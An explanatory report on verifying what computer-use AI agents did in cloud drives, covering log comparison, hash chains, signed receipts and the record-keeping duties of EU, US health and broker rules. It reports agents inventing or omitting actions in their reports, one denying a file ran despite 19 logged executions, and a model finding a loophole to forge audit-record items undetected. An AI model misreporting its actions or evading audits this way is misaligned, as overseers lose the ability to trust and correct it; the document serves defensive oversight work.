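| Claim | Action | No event | The action failed, or the event is late |
| Claim | No action | No event | The agent invented the claim |
| No claim | Action | Event | The agent left the action out of its report |
| No claim | No action | Event | Someone else acted, or the agent log is incomplete |

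An agent may also deny something it did. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes a test using local commands in which an agent reported that a suspicious file had never run, although independent logs had recorded 19 executions.

Even an exact match between the agent's report and the provider log doesn't show that the agent did the job well. The two would have matched in the run that lost invoice 1017.

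### Mismatches with innocent causes

One action can produce several events. Google marks each event in its Drive log as primary or a side effect of another event. Sharing a file with three people at once creates three primary events. Moving a file into a shared folder can also trigger a permission change, according to Google's guide to its Drive Activity API, a separate interface that programs can query.

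The program should keep side effects in the results, attached to the action that caused them. If the agent moved the invoices to "Archive 2026" by mistake, the sales team's new access might appear only as a side effect of the moves.

Several actions can also be recorded as one activity. Google's *Drive Activity API data model* gives examples of one activity that contains two file moves and another that contains edits two people made seven seconds apart. A program that compares the records has to count the individual actions inside each activity, because counting activities could show one move where the agent claimed 34.

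Late events are a bigger problem with Microsoft's log than with Google's, where events usually appear within minutes. michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data* quotes Microsoft as promising no specific time for records to appear, though OneDrive records are typically available after 60 to 90 minutes. According to LevelBlue's *Office 365 event latency*, events retrieved through Microsoft's programming interface can arrive out of order and sometimes 24 hours or more late.

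An event that reaches the log late can make a true claim look false, so the program should repeat the comparison a day later before anyone concludes that the agent reported a move that never happened. If the log has an event that the agent didn't report, the program should tell the user immediately, because an outsider may have gained access to the archive.

An event is harder to interpret if a person was working in the same account as the agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented case in which a mail gateway records four external emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log has only three. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The paper classes the case as "undecidable" until another record, such as the gateway's identifier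 for the sending program, resolves it.

It would be just as unclear who changed the sharing in the invoice job if the agent log had no matching action and the user had been working in Drive at the time. The user could remove the outsider's access without knowing who granted it, but blaming the agent would be a guess.

Sync programs add their own events. Google logs both a download and a sync event when Drive for desktop copies a file to a computer, so copying 40 invoices could add 80 events that match no claim. If the agent moves files in a synced folder while the laptop is offline, the moves can't reach Google until the connection returns, so a two-minute window would miss them. Google also logs automatic deletions from the trash, so each trashed invoice should produce another event 30 days later. The file ID links that event to the original deletion.

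### A test on coding agents

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two-way comparison on coding agents that ran commands but did not use a cloud drive. Normally only the harness, the software that runs the agent, records what happened. The researchers added a separate process that kept its own ledger of the messages between the harness and the model, the programs the agent started and the files it changed. They then checked the ledger and the harness's record for items that appeared in one but not the other.

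The researchers fixed the rules for the checks before the runs, then altered one item in each of 66 records. The checks found 64 of the alterations. The check for invented items flagged none of 84 unaltered records. The check for missing items correctly flagged 15 of them, because SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had itself left out some of the model's tool calls.

Reading only the harness's record worked much worse. On another set of 115 altered records, one of the best model readers noticed 49% of the alterations, and panels of three people noticed 37%.

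Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false items that the checks would miss. It found a loophole by copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. All 35 such attempts passed, because one ledger item could support any number of items in the record. When the researchers allowed each ledger item to count only once, all 50 attempts in the next round failed. The same loophole would let an agent claim one deletion twice, so the procedure for the invoice job crosses off each event.

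The researchers' ledger took 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked because it saved repeated copies of some files. Without the repeats, it needed 1.08 times as much. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. For a cloud drive, the provider's log already serves part of the ledger's purpose because the agent's software doesn't write it.

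### Chaining the entries

If the accountant asks in February about a missing invoice, the administrator needs to know that nobody has changed the agent log since December. Administrators can't delete entries from Google's log, but an agent log may be an ordinary file on a computer where the agent can edit files.

A hash chain makes later edits detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short code called a digest. Designers of these functions aim to make it practically impossible to find different data with the same digest. The software computes each entry's digest from the previous digest and the new event:

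new digest = hash(previous digest, new event)

*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, also includes a sequence number, so that a checker can identify gaps.

In a toy version of the chain, each type of event has a number. Starting from 10, each new digest is calculated by multiplying the previous digest by 7, adding the event's number, and keeping the last two digits. Someone later tries to hide the sharing change (35) by replacing it in the record with a view (20).

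| Event | Number | Original digest | Digest after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an invoice | 12 | 82 | 82 |
| Share the archive folder | 35, edited to 20 | 09 | 94 |
| Trash an invoice | 48 | 11 | 06 |

If the person changes only the event, a checker calculates 94 for the second entry, finds 09 in the log and knows something is wrong. If the person also changes the 09 to 94, the third entry no longer matches. But someone who can write to the whole log can recalculate every digest after the edit, and the chain will look consistent.

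The software in *AuditWeave* (2026) records about 44,600 chained events a second on one processor core, so it could rebuild a real chain of 41 events in about a millisecond.

The rebuilt chain in the example ends in 06, while the original ended in 11. Anyone who kept the 11 can detect the edit, so the newest digest has to be stored where the agent can't change it. A copy in the user's Drive or Gmail doesn't help if the agent works in a browser where the user is signed in to both. *aiAuthZ* suggests an object-locked bucket, which is online storage that prevents changes to saved files, or a public append-only log.

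If the user's company controls both the log and the saved digest, an outsider still has to trust the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about any log that an operator keeps in its own systems. A company that expects a dispute with its accountant could send the accountant the latest digest after each job.

### The cost of a chain

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured how much protection each layer of such a system adds. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions. A plain hash chain revealed the changes at nine positions but not at the last entry, because no later digest depended on that entry. It also did not detect forks, in which someone keeps two internally consistent versions of a log and shows them to different people.

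Their full system combines the digests of every 100 events into one and publishes it on a public blockchain. The system detected every change they tried. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. They estimate that publishing the digests for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits.

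This added time is trivial compared with the seconds an agent spends choosing each click. Batch size matters more for a small job. The 40 actions in the invoice job wouldn't fill a batch of 100, so the software should also save a digest outside the agent's reach when the job ends.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that full screenshots of a thousand steps need hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes, while text pointers need about half a megabyte. To save space, the chain can include a digest of each screenshot instead of the screenshot itself. *aiAuthZ* uses a similar design for other sensitive content, so that an organisation can erase old content and still check the chain. A company could delete its screenshots of invoices after six months without breaking the chain, though it could no longer see what was on the screen.

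### Events that were false or missing from the start

A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false when the software wrote it, or that the software never recorded an event. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and then made aider falsify its record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but comparing the record with the outside ledger exposed the falsification every time.

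Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In the invoice job, for example, suppose the agent only moves and deletes invoices in one case, while in another it also shares the archive folder but its software doesn't record the sharing. The two agent logs are identical, including every digest, so no check that reads only the agent log can distinguish the two cases.

The provider log would normally show the difference. But Google warns that in rare cases an event never reaches its log, so a log with no sharing event doesn't fully prove that nobody shared the folder. The administrator should also check who has access to the folder now.

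### Who signs the record

Software can also sign a log entry with a secret key. The signature shows that someone with the key produced the entry, so its value depends on who holds the key.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's own software signs a receipt for each tool call. If the model's output lists 5 files from a search but the receipt records 3, a checker can detect the error. It can also detect calls that the model invented or left out. The receipts offer no protection if the signing software is faulty or controlled by an attacker.

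*Agent Authenticator* (2026) gives the signing key to a separate component, which signs a record of every request that needs the user's credentials. The component also sends a regular signed signal, so stopping the component leaves a visible gap. But it can't observe edits to local files, which need no credentials, and must rely on the agent's software to report them. If an agent emptied a synced folder on a laptop, the record of the deletion would be no more trustworthy than an ordinary agent log.

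*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving a request should sign a receipt for it. For the invoice job, Google would sign a record of each deletion, encrypt it so that only the user could read it, and publish it in a public log. The agent couldn't forge the receipt because it wouldn't have Google's key. Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue such receipts, and that a service could collude with whoever runs the agent. The design also requires the agent to present a token with each request. An agent clicking in the user's signed-in browser presents the user's session instead, so Google couldn't link the receipt to the agent.

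*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need the service's cooperation. It uses a notarised transcript of an encrypted web connection to prove what a server sent, without any change to the server. In tests that used programming interfaces, requests with this proof typically took less than three times as long as ordinary ones. After the invoice job, a user could query the archive with this method to prove to the accountant which files Google listed there at that moment. Whoever runs the software can still withhold a transcript, so a missing one proves nothing about what the agent did.

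## What law and standards require of the records

Most legal duties to keep records of an agent's work depend on what is in the files, regardless of the tool used. A person whose agent tidies household invoices has almost none, but a clinic or a stockbroker has several, most of which lawmakers wrote before computer-use agents existed.

Suppose a receptionist at a clinic tells an agent to share a patient's folder with Dr Brandt, a heart specialist. The agent works in the receptionist's signed-in browser. It types "Brandt" into the sharing window, picks the wrong suggestion and shares the folder with a different Brandt, who once repaired the clinic's boiler. It then reports that Dr Brandt has the folder. Nine days later, the specialist's office calls to ask where the folder is.

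### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't mention screenshots, and appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for other systems.

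Providers, the companies that develop a system and market it under their own name, must keep the logs for at least six months under Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Someone using an agent for personal, non-professional purposes isn't a deployer, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The right period depends on the system's purpose and may be longer than six months. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change it.

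Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. A customer whose agent logs are on OpenAI's servers clearly controls the copies it has exported, but it is less clear whether it controls logs it could have exported but didn't. OpenAI now keeps its compliance logs for 30 days. If one of its agents were high-risk, OpenAI would probably have to keep that agent's Article 12 logs for much longer.

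None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them without changing the text of Articles 12, 19 or 26. For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A system already on the market by the relevant start date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies update their agents every few months, so whether an existing agent comes under the rules will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

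### When a file assistant is high-risk

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed within these areas are high-risk, and organizing invoices is not one of them. The July amendment also clarifies that AI used solely for convenience or automation, with no effect on safety, is not a safety component of a product.

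Even within the eight areas, a provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. The Act's recital 53 gives detecting duplicates and "smart solutions for file handling" as examples (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*). A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include an example close to the invoice job, in which a visa office's AI system files documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. The system could qualify for the exemption if it doesn't hide or filter out documents, judge their usefulness or suggest next steps. An agent that trashed the duplicates would have a weaker case, since a mistake could remove evidence from an applicant's file.

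General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. Companies sell agents such as ChatGPT's for a very wide range of office work. Read literally, the draft could make such a product high-risk even for a customer who only uses it to move 40 invoices.

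Asking a person to approve each action would not by itself change the classification. A customer can also take on a provider's duties by giving a general-purpose agent a high-risk purpose, for example if a university has one rank applicants. But the guidelines were still a consultation draft in May 2026 and aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. For now, an ordinary file assistant is usually not high-risk, but that conclusion is more certain for a tool sold only for filing than for a general-purpose agent.

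Sharing a patient's folder with a specialist is not on the Annex III list either. The list includes triage of emergency patients, so the clinic's position would change if it used the agent to sort folders by how urgently each patient needed care.

### Personal data in Europe

If the clinic is in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether the receptionist or the agent shared the folder. The amended AI Act expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected. The GDPR binds organisations that decide why and how to use personal data (controllers) and those that handle the data for them (processors). It exempts purely personal and household activities.

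The GDPR's accountability principle requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies. The regulation's security article requires protection appropriate to the risk, which is high for health records. Neither lists events to log or sets a fixed period for keeping logs, but a clinic that couldn't find out who had access to a patient's folder would struggle to meet either requirement.

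Once the clinic becomes aware of the breach, it has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also document the facts, the effects and what it did in response. If the risk to the patient is high, it must tell the patient. To meet these duties, the clinic needs to know when the wrong Brandt gained access, whether he opened anything and when it removed his access.

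The GDPR also restricts logging. A controller may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as necessary. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, calls the AI Act's six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. If the clinic's agent isn't high-risk, the clinic can't rely on that baseline and has to justify its own retention period.

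### Health records in the United States

A US clinic has a more direct logging duty under the Security Rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The rule binds most healthcare providers, health insurers and the business associates that handle patient data for them. Under eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, they must have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information, such as a cloud drive with patient folders. The rule also requires them to regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports, according to Chanrobles' *45 C.F.R. Subpart C*.

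The HIPAA rule covers a file clean-up like any other use of the drive, but it does not list the events to record or set a retention period for the logs, as D3Rx's *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))* points out. A separate provision requires organisations to keep their security policies, and records of any action the rule requires them to document, for six years. Whether that provision covers routine log entries is debatable. A clinic that keeps them for six years avoids the question but has to store far more data.

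The same section also requires the clinic to limit access to "persons or software programs" to which it has granted access rights, and to give each user a unique name or number for tracking. The rule doesn't expressly require a separate account for an agent. But if an agent works in the receptionist's session, the drive's log records its actions under the receptionist's name, which defeats the purpose of tracking. Of the binding rules covered here, this one provides the best legal argument for giving an agent its own account.

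ITECS's *HIPAA and AI in 2026* (2026) describes guidance from the US health department (HHS) that the drive company is generally a business associate, even if it can't read the encrypted files. The company behind the agent would probably be one too, because the screenshots it receives contain patient data. HIPAA's coverage is different if patients connect their own records to a consumer product. Paubox's *AI agents reaching into PHI* reports an analysis that found HIPAA does not cover five such products launched in early 2026, including ChatGPT Health.

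The clinic may also have to notify the patient, HHS and, in some cases, the media, as HHS requires for certain disclosures that the rules don't permit. It can avoid this if it shows a low probability that the information was compromised. One factor is whether the recipient viewed the information, so the drive's log could determine whether the clinic has to write to the patient. Any letter is due within 60 days of when the clinic discovered the breach, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. Reading the sharing settings back after the agent's click would have revealed the mistake on the first day.

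HHS has proposed a major revision of the Security Rule that would require organisations to list any AI software that touches patient data. The revision was still a proposal in mid-2026, according to Paubox's *Where to get reliable information on AI and HIPAA* (2026). The department's January 2026 security newsletter, summarised in Baker Donelson's *OCR's Latest HIPAA Guidance* (2026), covers secure system configuration, so it relates to agents only indirectly.

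### Brokers' records

US broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers or for themselves, must make the records listed in Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and keep them as Rule 17a-4 prescribes. They must keep business communications for three years and some core records, such as ledgers, for six. If an agent tidying a folder permanently deletes the only copy of such a record before its retention period ends, the deletion itself breaks the rule.

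Rule 17a-4 requires a firm that keeps records electronically either to store them in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or to keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, including, where applicable, the identity of the individual responsible. The word "individual" fits an employee better than an agent working in the employee's browser. An ordinary drive folder whose owner can empty the trash would not meet either condition by itself.

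It is less clear whether the firm must keep the conversation with the agent. Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, find compelling arguments on both sides, because a prompt may be just a software command but may also function like a message or an internal memo. The instruction "delete the 6 duplicates" looks like a command, while an agent's closing report that an employee forwards to a manager looks more like a memo. The SEC and FINRA, which supervises broker-dealers, haven't directly answered the question. Diamond and Sheridan suggest that cautious firms limit staff to approved AI tools that save prompts and outputs.

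In the *GenAI* chapter of its report for 2026, FINRA warns that an agent may act beyond the authority its user intended, and that long chains of reasoning can make the agent's results hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. These are suggestions, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision and records still apply. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* describes strong logging as an emerging baseline expectation, even without a formal rule change.

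### Voluntary standards

Voluntary standards are more precise about what a log should contain. SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is compulsory for US federal agencies and optional for most companies. Its control on audit records calls for the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or other entities involved. An "entity" can be software, so the wording suits an agent with its own account.

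The same catalogue has an optional enhancement that limits the personal information in audit records. It also has a control for recording the content of a user's session, which is closer to a requirement for screenshots than anything in the binding rules. NIST doesn't include session recording in its standard sets of controls, even for high-impact systems, and tells organisations to consult lawyers before using it. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents. The paper covers auditing agents' actions, but it proposes a project and sets no requirements.

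ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, has a control under which an organisation decides when to record event logs, but records them at least while the AI system is in use. ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security, has a control on producing, storing, protecting and analysing logs. Neither standard sets a retention period or requires screenshots. Adopting them is voluntary, but a customer can make them binding by contract. For example, a clinic could require its software supplier to be certified to either one.

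### The patient folder under each rule

The table compares the records that the main rules would require after the agent shared the folder with the wrong Brandt. The AI Act column shows what would be required if the clinic's agent were high-risk and the duties had started, neither of which is true today. The rules for broker-dealers don't apply to a clinic.

| Record | HIPAA | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
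| Who gained access, and when | Needed, as activity in the system | Needed, as a fact of the breach | Probably needed, as a sign of risk |
| Whether the recipient opened the folder | Needed to assess the breach | Needed to describe its effects | Not specified |
| Whether the agent or the receptionist clicked | Unclear when they share an account | Not specified | Not specified |
| The receptionist's instruction | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
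| The screenshot before the click | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| How long to keep the records | Six years for required documentation, no set period for logs | As long as necessary | At least six months |

The clinic may still need a record marked "Not specified" in the table. Without the receptionist's instruction, it might find it hard to show an investigating authority that it had dealt with the cause. But no rule in the table mentions the instruction, so a clinic that never saved it could argue that it had no duty to.

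The rules don't settle whether the clinic must keep a record of the screen the agent saw. Without that record, the clinic faces the same difficulty as the administrator looking into invoice 1017. The sharing window may have listed two people as "M. Brandt" and cut off their email addresses, or the list may have moved just before the click. In the first case, the clinic should require the agent to type the full address.

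A screenshot of the sharing window would probably also show the patient's name and perhaps the names of other patients' folders. In the US, the screenshot would be electronic health information, so the place where the clinic stores it would need its own access limits and audit log. However, when a US clinic uses Claude in Chrome with Anthropic's HIPAA settings, the exported transcripts leave out those sessions.

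Google keeps its log entries for only six months, but the clinic may have to keep its account of the breach for six years. So the clinic should copy the relevant entries into the incident file as soon as it learns of the mistake.

### How much to record

The case for fuller logging is that an organisation can't explain or correct actions it can't reconstruct. In 2025, FINRA fined the brokerage Ally Invest $850,000 for failing to preserve more than 22 million business communications, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*. Without them, the firm couldn't fully answer dozens of regulatory inquiries. The messages had nothing to do with AI agents, but a firm without a record of its agent's deletions would face the same difficulty.

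The securities industry wants to keep fewer records. Its trade association, SIFMA, argues in *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today’s Communications Practices* that the present rules raise costs without a matching benefit to investors. Gibson Dunn, a law firm, sets out a proposal that would exclude the inputs and outputs of AI tools from the communications a firm must retain. That would settle the question Diamond and Sheridan raise, but it could remove the duty to keep the instruction that led an agent to delete a client's file. The requirements may change, since Rule 17a-4 is back on the SEC's agenda for 2026, according to WatersTechnology's *Are recordkeeping rules ripe for updates?*

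More than 100 US hospital and provider groups make a similar argument about cost. They want HHS to withdraw its revision of the Security Rule, and cite the department's own estimate of about $9 billion for the first year. That figure covers the whole revision, so it is a poor guide to the cost of logging an agent's work. Text records of that work take up far less space than screenshots.

Cost therefore gives the clinic little reason to leave out the instruction, the action, the file ID or the email address of anyone who gains access. Data minimisation, however, is a strong reason not to save a screenshot of every patient record the agent opens. The compromise of keeping only the screenshots around risky actions would suit the clinic too, and the clinic could delete most of them after a short time.

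Keeping screenshots for only a short period is risky too. The clinic didn't learn of its mistake for nine days, so if it had deleted screenshots after a week, it would have lost the picture of the sharing window. The clinic also needs a way to stop automatic deletion once someone reports a problem. Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office can order a company it supervises to retain the data needed to check compliance, but this doesn't help if the company has already deleted the screenshots.
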